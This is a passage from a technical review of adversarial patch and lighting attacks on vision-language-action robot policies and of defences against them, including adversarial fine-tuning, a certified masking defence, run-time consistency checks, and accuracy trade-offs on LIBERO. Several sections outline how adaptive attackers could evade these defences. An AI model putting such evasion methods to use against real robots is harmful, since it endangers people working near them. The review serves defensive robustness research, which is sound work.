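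A determined attacker could probably do more damage than this. Optimizing the two patches separately misses any pattern that works only when each camera sees its own half. EDPA-AF also trains against EDPA, which doesn't target the action. Wang and colleagues' UADA, which does, damaged Xu and colleagues' hardened OpenVLA more than EDPA did, especially on Spatial. An equivalent attack on OpenVLA-OFT would have to use its continuous outputs instead of action tokens, which is easy because gradients pass directly through those outputs.

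The number of times the attacker tries also matters. When Tae and Lee ran UADA three times on π0.5, the results varied greatly. An attacker would keep the best patch, so a fair test should report the policy's worst result over several optimization runs rather than the average or a single attempt.

### A patch that attacks attention

An attack can also be unfamiliar because its objective differs from the one used in training. AGSD, the patch that draws the action tokens' attention to itself, is the clearest example. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports that OpenVLA with EDPA-AF failed an average of 96.6% of episodes under AGSD, compared with 65.8% under EDPA. It completed only 9.8% of episodes under AGSD on Spatial, its best suite.

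EDPA-AF evidently taught the encoder to correct only the kinds of feature errors that EDPA patches cause, along with the mild ones from random patches. If the encoder had learned to restore the correct features behind any patch, the backbone would have received nearly normal input and its attention would have stayed nearly normal. AGSD patches cover about the same area as EDPA patches, so patch size does not explain the failure.

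SARF trains the encoder to keep the action tokens' attention in place. With this defense, OpenVLA averaged 71.4% success under AGSD when the researchers re-optimized the patch against the hardened policy. Success ranged from 85.8% on Object to 43.2% on Long.

This result is almost suspiciously good. A random patch left the same policy at 75.4%, so optimizing the patch lowered its score by only four more points. By contrast, re-optimized EDPA patches lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by up to 41 points more than fixed ones did. Either SARF is remarkably robust or the attack's optimizer got stuck.

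AGSD's optimizer may work poorly against SARF because the main part of the AGSD objective is the attention that SARF trains the encoder to hold steady. If SARF makes this attention respond very little to small changes in the patch, its gradient becomes tiny, and an attack that follows it will make slow progress even if harmful patches exist. Tramèr and colleagues would advise choosing an objective that the defence does not train on, such as the error in the final action, and optimizing it from scratch against the SARF policy. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports tests with UADA, UPA and EDPA, but it describes only the AGSD patch as re-optimized.

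Enlarging the patch would be another useful check. Any policy should fail nearly always when a patch covers half the image, so if SARF's success rate barely fell as the patch grew, that would suggest the attack is broken. The published simulation tests of SARF use only one patch size, 5% of the image.

The same group designed AGSD and SARF. Its members also wrote the SN-TRV study, so the re-optimized results for EDPA-AF come from researchers with a competing defence. This isn't evidence of bias, but a team choosing its own test will naturally think of the weakness it has already fixed. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang report the same 96.6% average for EDPA-AF under their smoother patch, but this figure is probably not a separate measurement.

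No outside group appears to have published a test of SARF or a retest of EDPA-AF with new patches. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* leaves adaptive attacks by third parties to future work. Other groups have confirmed only that the attacks work. In two separate studies, EDPA left an undefended OpenVLA with a success rate of 3% or less. I would trust the ranking of SARF above EDPA-AF more than the figures for exactly how robust SARF is.

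### What a certificate can promise

A policy that has survived many attacks might still fail against the next one. A certified defence tries to avoid this problem by proving a statement about every attack of a given kind. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certified defence for robot policies that this report covers. The defence runs alongside the policy and doesn't depend on adversarial training.

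CertVLA covers up parts of the image. It uses a set of $K$ square masks, arranged so that wherever a patch of up to a certain size lies, at least one mask hides it completely. The policy first computes an action chunk $A_i$ with only mask $i$ in place. It then adds each mask $j$ in turn to get the chunks $A_{i,j}$. The defence accepts $A_i$ if adding a second mask never changes it much:

$$\frac{d(A_{i,j},\,A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon} \le \tau \quad \text{for every } j$$

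Here $d$ measures the difference between two chunks, $Q_{i,j}$ is how much that pair of masks usually changes the action without an attack, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\tau$ is the tolerance.

The proof is short. One of the second masks, say $j^*$, hides the patch. Once both masks are applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the attacker could not influence the action $A_{i,j^*}$. The accepted chunk $A_i$ is close to that action. This holds for a patch with any colours, optimized in any way, including against CertVLA itself, and even if the patch moves between decisions.

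The guarantee covers the robot's actions but not its success at the task. A robot that always acts as it would with part of its view masked may still drop the bowl. To prove that the task succeeds, Lu and colleagues also have to assume that actions this close to the ones chosen from a masked view always complete it. They support that assumption with experiments because nobody can prove it for a real policy.

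CertVLA was tested on LIBERO against patches and against harmful textures on objects. An episode counts as certified if the robot completes the task and every decision passes the check.

| Policy | Patch, completed | Patch, certified | Texture, completed | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
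| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under patch attacks was 94%, only about three points below the 97.1% that Kim and colleagues measured without an attack. Texture attacks reduced its success more, to 40% on Long.

The certified percentages are the share of episodes that passed under the particular attacks tested. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, certified accuracy is usually a lower bound that holds under any allowed attack. A different attack could not push an accepted action far from the masked prediction, but it could make more decisions fail the check, and the robot would then act without any guarantee. The certificate is better described as a run-time signal of when the actions can be trusted.

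Lu and colleagues set the tolerance near the median score of unattacked episodes, so only about half of new unattacked episodes should pass every check. OpenVLA-OFT passed far more often than that while under attack, possibly because the episodes used to set the tolerance were harder than those in the test. The proof doesn't depend on this, but a higher tolerance makes "close to" a weaker guarantee.

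CertVLA's guarantee also requires the whole attack to fit inside one square of known size in each camera's view. One set of experiments certified squares of up to 38 pixels, smaller than the 50-pixel patches that most attackers use. Certifying larger squares lowered both success rates. A sticker that fits within the square from a distance may appear too large as the wrist camera approaches. The guarantee does not cover altered instructions or changes to the whole frame.

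The main practical drawback is probably speed. With $K$ masks, the published algorithm runs the policy $K+2$ times per decision if the first mask passes all its checks, and up to $K^2+K+1$ times if masks keep failing only at their last check. With a grid of 64 masks, that is 66 to 4,161 runs. At OpenVLA's usual rate of about six runs a second, even 66 in a row would take about 11 seconds. Running many masked images together would shorten this, and policies that output actions in chunks need fewer decisions. Even so, the added computation is heavy compared with EDPA-AF or SARF, which add no running time.

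In ten trials on a real robot, a patch reduced π0.5's successes from nine to four. CertVLA raised the number to six, three of which had a full certificate.

### Two defences that work while the robot runs

Two cheaper run-time methods leave the policy's weights alone and give no guarantee. The first starts from a fact that no sticker can change, the position of the robot's own joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* combines the joint readings with the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the wrist and gripper should appear in the image. It also finds the squares of the image whose feature vectors look most like a robot to the encoder. The mismatch between the two is

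$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, r_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of robot-like evidence in square $k$ and $r_k$ is that square's distance from the nearest place where the robot should be.

Many patches create robot-like features where there is no robot, which raises $D$. This fits Xu and colleagues' observation that their patches looked a little like robot arms. When $D$ crosses a threshold, the defence blocks the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, one after another, until $D$ is back below the threshold. The threshold can be set without examples of attacks. It detected 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean frames.

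The second method, from *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), chooses image repairs by testing how the policy reacts to them. It looks for image regions that keep attracting attention when the arm's position doesn't explain why. It then blurs, greys out or fills in each region in several ways, and prefers the edits that draw attention away from the region and make the policy more certain of its next action. It repeats the full comparison every 20 steps and keeps the chosen edit in between.

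Both teams tested OpenVLA on all four LIBERO suites against some of the same attacks. The table gives average success.

| Attack | Consistency check: without → with | RECLAIM: without → with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% → 68.0% | 68.8% → 67.5% |
| UADA | 0% → 64.3% | 0% → 52.9% |
| EDPA | 0.3% → 62.0% | 3.3% → 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% → 63.0% | 0% → 54.6% |
| UPA | 4.8% → 61.5% | 8.8% → 38.3% |

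The consistency check recovered over 90% of ordinary performance in every row, although the teams made and placed their patches differently. On π0, it helped most against VLA-Hijack, an attack that suppresses the robot's own features, raising average success from 21% to 89%. In 20 trials on a real robot, a UPA patch reduced OpenVLA's successes from 19 to 5, and the check brought them back to 16.

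Without an attack, RECLAIM lowered success on Long from 50% to 30%, a loss that its overall average doesn't show. The sample was small (10 successes out of 20 fell to 6), but a plain grey patch produced a similar drop over 60 episodes, from 53% to 28%. Editing the image can evidently remove something the robot needs, and a long task gives this more chances to happen. RECLAIM also doubles the average time per step, from 265 to 549 milliseconds. That average understates the delays a moving robot would face, because each full comparison takes 5.9 seconds.

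Neither method has been tested hard enough. Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM only against patches made in advance, without regard to the defence. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM could look for a patch that still causes harm but attracts little attention, so that RECLAIM doesn't select any region for repair.

The consistency check did face two adaptive attacks, both on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. Each added a penalty to UADA, one for disturbing the robot's features and the other for raising $D$. With a small penalty, the patches still worked but the defence could detect them, and with a large one, they did about as little harm as random noise. This is good evidence that UADA depends on confusing the policy about where the robot is.

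But both attacks are versions of UADA. An attacker could instead target how the policy represents the bowl or the plate, leaving the robot's features intact, and the developers acknowledge that the defence can't stop every attack of this kind. They expect such patches to transfer poorly between tasks, which would help a policy whose tasks are secret more than one running a public benchmark. The check also assumes that the camera hasn't moved, so a knock that turns it by a few degrees can look like an attack.

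A hardened policy could in principle use either method as a second layer of defense. The consistency check would first need new measurements of the robot's features from the hardened encoder, because training may have shifted them. Combining the defenses might also give protection that neither gives alone, since a patch strong enough to defeat the hardened encoder might have to distort the robot's features more, making it easier to detect. This is a guess, but testing it would take little effort.

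## Measurements of ordinary task success after hardening

In the published LIBERO tests, hardening a VLA policy directly has lowered its average clean success rate by 0.3 to about 3.6 percentage points. A weight change transferred from another suite has lowered it by as much as 10 points. Researchers had reason to expect larger losses in most of these cases, because the first experiments with adversarially trained robot controllers went badly.

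### A carrier robot and its operator

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues tested adversarial training on a four-wheeled carrier robot that follows its operator at a distance of about a metre. The robot runs two networks. One classifies camera images by whether the operator is making the gesture that switches the robot on, the gesture that switches it off, or neither. The other converts readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR) into one of seven driving commands.

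They defined three kinds of error. In a transient error, the network gets one input wrong but handles all very similar inputs correctly. In a conditional error, the average loss is above a threshold in one region of inputs and below it everywhere else. A systematic error affects every input.

The gesture network was a ResNet50 image classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned its last few layers on 1,825 images, using a one-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. They ran the robot through seven scenarios and counted the misread gestures that switched it on or off.

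| Largest change in training | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean accuracy on new images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

The 18 errors were spread over all seven scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues classed them as transient. But the second column suggests that the network trained on changes of up to 2 had a more basic problem, because guessing among three classes would give about 33%. It never learned to resist the attack, even on its own training images, probably because retraining only the last few layers left it unable to form robust features. Since it lost accuracy without becoming robust, it is poor evidence of how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust.

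The driving network was trained with a stricter method that proves an upper limit on the loss across a whole region of inputs. The aim was for the robot never to drive forward when something was within 20 centimetres. At the first level, this rule applied when three neighbouring laser rays detected an obstacle. At the second, one ray was enough, and the third also covered a wider range of readings from the other rays.

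The ordinary network completed all seven driving scenarios, while the networks trained at the first, second and third levels completed five, four and none. Accuracy on new scans was 84.7% for the ordinary network and 76.8%, 73.4% and 53.2% for the other three. At the first two levels, the robot failed only while driving forward, close to the situations the rule covered, so these were conditional errors. The third network failed in every scenario, which comes close to a systematic error.

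However, the scenarios didn't reveal that an altered laser scan could make the ordinary network select forward motion when a large object was 10 centimetres away.

### 456 more models

A year later, Lechner and colleagues trained 456 models to see whether newer techniques would reduce the loss of accuracy. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

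One task was steering a car in a simulator. The networks had between 0.44 million and 7.7 million parameters and learned from recordings of a human driver. Most of the networks trained without adversarial training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, which the training data included. After adversarial training with the larger pixel changes, up to 8 out of 255, no network drove safely. Adversarial training also made every type of network drive much worse in unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

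For gesture recognition, they fine-tuned all the layers this time and collected 459 new test images. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations over five training runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy on validation images under an attack that can change each colour value by up to 8.

| Network | Largest change in training | Robust accuracy | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | 0 | 2.3% ± 1.9 | 93.5% ± 3.8 |
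| ResNet50 | 4 | 77.0% ± 3.8 | 68.6% ± 3.2 |
| ResNet101 (43 million) | 0 | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 85.9% ± 7.3 |
| ResNet101 | 4 | 44.4% ± 0.2 | 41.5% ± 1.2 |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | 0 | 20.8% ± 11.0 | 85.9% ± 2.5 |
| ViT-Large | 2 | 67.1% ± 9.9 | 89.6% ± 3.2 |
| ViT-Large, with weight perturbation | 8 | 89.7% ± 0.6 | 88.9% ± 3.1 |

Lechner and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Taken literally, that doesn't fit their table, where the ResNet50 gained 74.7 points under attack and lost 24.9 without one. In the body of the paper, they make the narrower claim that newer techniques brought single-digit improvements, while adversarial training did about ten times as much damage.

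The largest vision transformer, ViT-Large, became far more robust with no measurable loss of clean accuracy, so even the narrower claim doesn't hold for it. Its accuracy was still below that of the best ordinarily trained network, a small vision transformer with 94.1%. It was also just below the 90% that Lechner and colleagues thought the physical robot needed, though they based that figure on easier validation images. ResNet101 seems to have stopped learning. Its scores of 44.4% and 41.5% are about what a network would get by always answering "neither gesture".

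They also repeated the laser-scanner experiment with networks up to 16 times as large, which added about two points of accuracy. None of the networks with a safety guarantee reached 80%, the level the researchers considered necessary for acceptable driving, while the ordinary networks scored about 83% to 85%.

### The same measurement on VLA policies

The next table shows clean success on LIBERO before and after hardening. The last column gives the standard deviation across random seeds for individual suites, where the researchers published it.

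| Hardening | Policy and suites | Before | After | Change in points | Seed deviation in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA, all four | 74.7% | 73.2% | −1.5 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| SARF | OpenVLA, all four | 76.8% | 76.5% | −0.3 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA | π0, all four | 96.0% | 95.5% | −0.5 | not published |
| EDPA-AF | π0, Long | 81.0% | 78.6% | −2.4 | not published |
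| SN-TRV | π0, Long | 81.0% | 75.8% | −5.2 | not published |
| Spatial update alone | π0, Long | 81.0% | 71.0% | −10.0 | not published |

The first row combines larger changes that partly cancel. In Xu and colleagues' tests, EDPA-AF lowered OpenVLA's clean success by 3.8 points on Spatial, 5.3 on Object and 0.9 on Long, but raised it by 4.1 on Goal. The losses on Spatial and Object are several times the deviations across seeds, so they are probably not due to chance.

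The gain on Goal is less convincing because it depends on the baseline success rate before hardening. Xu and colleagues report a baseline of 73.1%, but *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports 79.2%, which would turn the gain into a drop of 2.0 points. Using that paper's baselines for all four suites increases EDPA-AF's average drop in success from 1.5 to about 3.6 points.

It is unclear which team's starting figures are better. For the original OpenVLA, Fu and colleagues list 74.0% on Goal, close to Xu and colleagues' figure, but only 69.6% on Object, where Xu and colleagues measured 88.0%. That 18-point difference for an unhardened policy is far larger than any average loss in the table, so before-and-after comparisons are reliable only when the same team measured both figures.

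With SARF, clean success fell by 0.2 points each on Spatial, Object and Goal and by 0.4 on Long. These losses are surprisingly similar, since with seed deviations of up to 2 points one would expect at least one suite to change more by chance, in either direction. Testing both policies from the same starting positions would reduce the variation, but probably not this much.

Xu and colleagues also probably ran the same hardened network three times with different seeds, instead of training three networks, so these deviations would not include variation between training runs. Another training run might produce a policy with a noticeably different clean success rate.

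When Guo and colleagues changed RobustVLA's training settings one at a time, clean success ranged from 93.8% to 96.2%, a spread nearly five times the reported half-point loss. With action noise limited to 0.015, 0.03 and 0.06, clean success was 95.8%, 95.5% and 93.9%, respectively. The drop looks like a real effect of training on stronger noise, and the strongest noise did not make the policy more robust to action perturbations. Domain randomization, which avoids the worst-case search, reached 94.8%, so avoiding that search did not protect clean success.

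Zhang and colleagues provide the widest comparison, covering OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 on Goal and Long. Across these six cases, clean success fell by an average of 1.7 points with EDPA-AF, 2.2 with SN-TRV and 6.6 with the Spatial update alone. EDPA-AF lowered success in all six, which suggests a small but real loss. However, the EDPA-AF results for OpenVLA match Xu and colleagues' figures, so those two cases may combine measurements from different experiments.

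The Spatial update lowered π0's success rate on Long by 10 points, a drop too large to be chance. SN-TRV lowered it by 5.2 points, about twice the standard error of that drop, assuming 500 episodes per condition. SN-TRV did not lower OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Goal, and lowered it by only 0.8 points on Long.

The results give little evidence that hardening reduces success more on longer tasks. Averaged over the three policies and three kinds of hardening, the loss was 3.3 points on Goal and 3.8 on Long. Xu and colleagues found the largest loss on Object and a loss of less than a point on Long. If hardening added a small risk to every step, longer tasks should lose more, so the added errors may occur mostly at particular moments, such as grasping.

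### Why the losses might be smaller

One likely reason is that VLA methods explicitly preserve the policy's behaviour on clean images. EDPA-AF gives half the weight in its loss to keeping clean features unchanged, and Guo and colleagues keep π0's ordinary training loss. The training formula for the 2021 gesture network had only the worst-case term.

SARF's ablation supports this explanation, since removing the feature loss lowered clean success on Spatial from 85.6% to 68.4%.

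The transfer results are also consistent with this. EDPA-AF anchored the Spatial update using images from Spatial, so the update was not constrained to preserve features that matter only on Goal or Long. Its average loss of clean success on those two suites was almost four times that of direct hardening. Applying the Spatial and Object updates to OpenVLA-OFT in full lowered clean success even more, from 97.2% to 86.4% on Goal and from 93.2% to 76.8% on Long.

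But distance from the original weights doesn't fully explain the differences in clean success. The plain average of the two updates moves the encoder in the same direction as SN-TRV but less far, yet its clean success on Goal was lower (94.6% versus 97.2%). Sampling error could account for much of this difference.

Patches may also be easier to train against than whole-image noise. A patch covers only a small part of the image, so the encoder can still use fine detail elsewhere. Noise over the whole frame can corrupt every faint visual cue, and a network that stops relying on those cues may lose accuracy, as in Tsipras and colleagues' trade-off theorem.

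Guo and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Their training included a search over whole-image changes of up to 8/255, the largest that Lechner and colleagues used, yet π0 lost only half a point. Keeping the ordinary training loss may have mattered more than the area attacked. Alternatively, π0 may have lost little because it gained little robustness to optimized pixel changes. Guo and colleagues tested it only on random camera faults, so their results don't rule this out.

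Model size could also matter. OpenVLA's encoder alone is about twice the size of Lechner and colleagues' largest network, and its pretraining was much broader. The results for ViT-Large are encouraging, but ResNet101 did worse than the smaller ResNet50 when both trained on changes of up to 4, so adding parameters doesn't reliably help. Isolating the effect of size would require hardening small and large versions of the same VLA policy in the same way.

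Finally, LIBERO may be too easy to reveal much of the damage. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* gives average clean success rates between 96.52% and 98.10% for six recent models, and a meaningful change can look tiny that close to 100%. After EDPA-AF, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Goal fell from 97.2% to 96.4%, which is a 23% reduction in its odds of success. The same proportional reduction in odds would lower a success rate of 53.8% to 47.3%, a loss of 6.5 points.

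Saturation can't explain OpenVLA's small losses, though. Its clean success on Long is only about 54%, so it could have fallen much further, but it lost 0.4 points with SARF and 0.9 to 2.8 points with EDPA-AF.

The similarity between test and training conditions is a more serious concern, since it affects even the suites where success is low. *APT* (2026) describes LIBERO as mainly a measure of task completion under conditions like those in training. In *RoboSeed* (2026), one policy completed 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO episodes but 80.03% of the 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus, which changes features such as the lighting, the camera position and the wording. On the Goal suite, its success fell from 97.60% to 75.38%. This policy had not been hardened, but its results show that a policy with a high LIBERO score can fail much more often when conditions change.

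Hardening could cause a hidden loss of colour perception, which *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) links with robustness to lighting. Lechner and colleagues' driving experiment also raises concern because adversarial training made driving much worse in unfamiliar autumn conditions.

### How often attacks must occur

Suppose hardening lowers clean success by $c$ points and raises attacked success by $g$ points, and a share $q$ of all runs are under attack. The change in average success is

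$$qg-(1-q)c$$

which is positive when

$$q>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

With SN-TRV, π0's clean success on the Long suite fell from 81.0% to 75.8%, so $c$ is 5.2. Its success under fixed EDPA patches rose from 32.8% to 71.4%, so $g$ is 38.6. The break-even point is $c/(c+g)$ = 5.2/43.8, or about 12%. If 119 of 1,000 runs were under attack, hardening would add about 46 successes among them and remove about 46 among the other 881.

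| Hardening | Policy and suites | Attack | $c$ | $g$ | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARF | OpenVLA, all four | re-optimized AGSD | 0.3 | 71.4 | 0.4% |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA-OFT, Long | fixed EDPA | 0.6 | 75.2 | 0.8% |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA-OFT, Long | re-optimized EDPA | 0.6 | 33.8 | 1.7% |
| Guo and colleagues' RobustVLA | π0, all four | average of 17 perturbations | 0.5 | 14.0 | 3.4% |
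| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA, all four | EDPA | 1.5 | 34.2 | 4.2% |
| EDPA-AF | π0, Long | fixed EDPA | 2.4 | 39.8 | 5.7% |
| SN-TRV | π0, Long | fixed EDPA | 5.2 | 38.6 | 12% |
| Spatial update alone | π0, Long | fixed EDPA | 10.0 | 30.8 | 25% |
| EDPA-AF | OpenVLA, all four | AGSD | 1.5 | 3.4 | 31% |

EDPA-AF on OpenVLA breaks even at an attack share of 4.2% under EDPA and 31% under AGSD. Using the starting figures from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* raises the AGSD share to about 51%. Lechner and colleagues' ResNet50 lost much more clean performance, but it breaks even at 25% because it also gained so much under attack.

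If only one run in a thousand were under attack, none of the defences in the table would raise average success. That rate may be realistic for a robot in a private workshop where nobody has a reason to attack it. Guo and colleagues' method differs because many of its perturbations are ordinary faults that could affect far more than 3.4% of runs. But its average gain of 14 points weights all 17 perturbations equally, and a real robot might mostly encounter the mild ones.

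Small errors in $c$ also change the break-even share substantially. For SN-TRV on π0's Long suite, given sampling error alone, the clean loss could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10 points, and the break-even share from almost zero to about 21%. Losses on unfamiliar tasks would raise these shares too. If SARF lowered success in everyday use by 5 points instead of 0.3, its break-even share would rise from 0.4% to 6.5%.

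The formula also treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure under attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes

$$\frac{c}{c+kg}$$

With $k$ at 10, SN-TRV's share for π0 on Long drops from 12% to 1.3%. An attacker who can choose when to attack might cause this kind of unusually harmful failure, for example when a person's hand is near the gripper.

But hardening could also change how a robot fails when nobody is attacking it, and success rates don't measure that. A robot that stops short of the bowl and one that sweeps it off the table both count as failures. In Lechner and colleagues' tests of a laser-guided robot, the ordinary network completed two more scenarios than the network with the mildest safety rule, but an altered scan could make the ordinary network drive the robot into someone standing in front of it. Many operators would accept completing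 two fewer scenarios to prevent that kind of failure.

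## Diagnostic tests of generalization after hardening

Hardening can remove an ability from a VLA policy without lowering its LIBERO score if no LIBERO task depends on that ability. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka found such a case in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*. After training that protected it from hostile lighting, SmolVLA chose between a red ball and a blue one almost at random.

### An optimized spotlight

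The FLARE attack adds a spotlight to the simulated scene and searches for the settings that do the most harm. It tries 300 settings, the first 50 at random and the rest by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next one. A setting scores higher if the task fails, and also the further the arm strays from its normal path and final position. The search needs no gradients and took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

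The optimized spotlight reduced SmolVLA's success rate to 0% on Spatial, Object and Long. It reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 84.0% to 1.6% on Spatial, from 64.8% to 11.2% on Object and from 54.8% to 10.4% on Long.

The obvious remedy is broad colour augmentation, which randomly changes the hue, saturation and brightness of the training images over much wider ranges than usual. This defence worked by the standard measures, because SmolVLA's success under the spotlight returned nearly to its clean level.

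### Success on greyscale images

Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the images during testing, without any further training.

| Suite | Undefended, colour | Undefended, greyscale | Augmented, colour | Augmented, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Long | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The augmented policy did equally well without colour, which is possible because LIBERO's tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour alone. Clean success on Spatial and Object did not reveal the change, though clean success on Long fell by 8.2 points.

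The greyscale test alone doesn't show whether either policy uses colour. The undefended policy may have failed because greyscale images were unfamiliar, and a policy that can work without colour might still use it when it is available. Finding out requires a task that depends on colour.

The loss probably lies outside the vision encoder, which stayed frozen while SmolVLA's action expert learned from the augmented images. Comparing only the encoder's features before and after this training would have shown no difference.

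### A red ball and a blue ball

For that task, the team used a small real arm with a front camera and a wrist camera. With a red and a blue ball both in view, the arm had to pick up the one named in the instruction. The policies learned from 240 demonstrations covering every arrangement of the two balls over four positions. The table covers 80 trials per condition, with wrong-colour grasp counts calculated from the published percentages.

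| Policy | Training | Clean success | Wrong colour | Attacked success | Wrong colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | ordinary | 78.8% | 2 | 21.3% | 14 |
| SmolVLA | broad colour augmentation | 48.8% | 37 | 37.5% | 40 |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 0 | 88.8% | 2 |
| π0.5 | ordinary | 47.5% | 35 | 18.8% | 23 |
| π0.5 | broad colour augmentation | 40.0% | 38 | 47.5% | 37 |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 51.3% | 39 | 55.0% | 33 |

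After broad augmentation, SmolVLA picked up the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times under normal lighting, about the rate expected by chance. It could still find and grasp a ball. With only one ball on the table, it succeeded in 77.5% of clean trials and 67.5% of attacked trials, compared with 67.5% and 0% for the undefended policy.

Whether the defence is worthwhile therefore depends on the task. With one ball, it helped under attack without measurably lowering clean success. With two, it lowered clean success by 30.0 points and raised attacked success by 16.2, so it would raise average success only if more than about 65% of runs were attacked.

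### Keeping the hue fixed

ChromaGuard, the remedy that Watanabe and colleagues propose, varies brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness over wide ranges but leaves hue unchanged. It is domain randomization, because it draws these changes at random, although they call it adversarial training. It takes about as much computation as ordinary augmentation.

Rerunning the FLARE search every 10,000 steps would be slow but feasible. Training SmolVLA for 200,000 steps in simulation took about 114 hours, and the 20 searches would add roughly 80 to 280 hours.

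With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA did better than the undefended policy even under normal lighting. Holding brightness fixed as well as hue lowered its success rate under attack from 88.8% to 60.0%, and using the usual narrow ranges lowered it to 45.0%. Holding saturation fixed made almost no difference, at 87.5%. None of these variants picked up a ball of the wrong colour under normal lighting, so preserving hue seems to be enough for the policy to tell red from blue.

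Red and pink are a harder pair to tell apart because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which ChromaGuard varies. ChromaGuard still succeeded in 82.5% of 40 clean trials, compared with 65.0% for the undefended policy and 50.0% with broad augmentation. This may be because a change applied to the whole image leaves the pink object paler than the red one. Under the spotlight, success was 72.5%, and in every failure the robot grasped the wrong object.

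The undefended π0.5 chose between the balls almost at random, and ChromaGuard didn't give it the ability to tell colours apart. Watanabe and colleagues attribute the near-random choices to π0.5's pretraining, but they didn't test that explanation. They also didn't test lighting that changes during an episode or attacks that adapt to the robot's behaviour as it moves.

### When a change alters the correct action

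The difference between the two kinds of training depends on the same condition as for reworded instructions: the demonstrated action is the right target only if the change does not alter the correct action. In an extreme case, training swaps red and blue in a share $q$ of the images but keeps the demonstrated action. If both arrangements of the balls are equally common and the instruction names the red ball, an image with the red ball on the left is paired with a reach to the left in a share $1-q$ of cases and a reach to the right in the rest. No policy can then match the demonstrations more often than $\max(q, 1-q)$, which is no better than guessing when $q = 1/2$.

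Real hue changes are less destructive than this. A shift that turns red into blue also turns blue into green, so the two balls' colors together still give a clue about which is which. But "go to the one that looks red" is no longer a reliable rule, and SmolVLA evidently didn't learn a better one.

The perturbations must leave the correct action unchanged on every task the robot may be given later, so checking only the training tasks isn't enough. In LIBERO, changing an image's hue almost never changes what the robot should do, so nearly every training target remained correct, but the policy still learned not to rely on colour.

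The same rule applies to positions. Moving the camera changes the whole picture but leaves the bowl where it was, so the demonstrated movement still works. Moving the bowl requires a different movement. One solution is to change the demonstration along with the scene, as Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, do for a small policy trained from scratch. They calculate each new gripper pose from the old one:

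$$\tilde T_{e} = \tilde T_{o}\, T_{o}^{-1}\, T_{e}$$

Here $T_e$ and $T_o$ are the original position and orientation of the gripper and the object, and the tildes mark the new ones. The gripper therefore approaches the object the same way wherever the object is. Singh and Kanjilal replay every new demonstration in the simulator and keep only those that complete the task. For an instruction such as "the bowl next to the plate", they move objects only slightly so that the description stays true.

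### What standard scores say about changed scenes

A policy that has memorized movements can score well on LIBERO, because the test tasks closely repeat the training tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) make larger changes to the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instructions, the task or the surroundings. Policies that completed over 90% of ordinary LIBERO episodes often completed none when the objects' positions or the task changed.

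Some of the failures are hard to explain except by memorization. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made almost the same movement as it had with the original instruction.

An average over all the LIBERO-PRO tests can hide a policy's failure on some kinds of test. OpenVLA averages 52%, yet it fails every test with moved objects or a changed task. Its successes come mostly from tests that alter appearance or wording, where a memorized movement still works. Singh and Kanjilal therefore also report a separate average for the position and task tests. On that average, six earlier policies scored between 0% and 11%, while RageVLA scored 55%.

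Another test checked whether RageVLA uses the object positions from its perception network. On the Object suite, shuffling those positions while leaving the camera images correct reduced success from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy did worst on altered object appearance in the Long suite, and appearance was the only feature that training had not varied.

### Training on the benchmark's own changes

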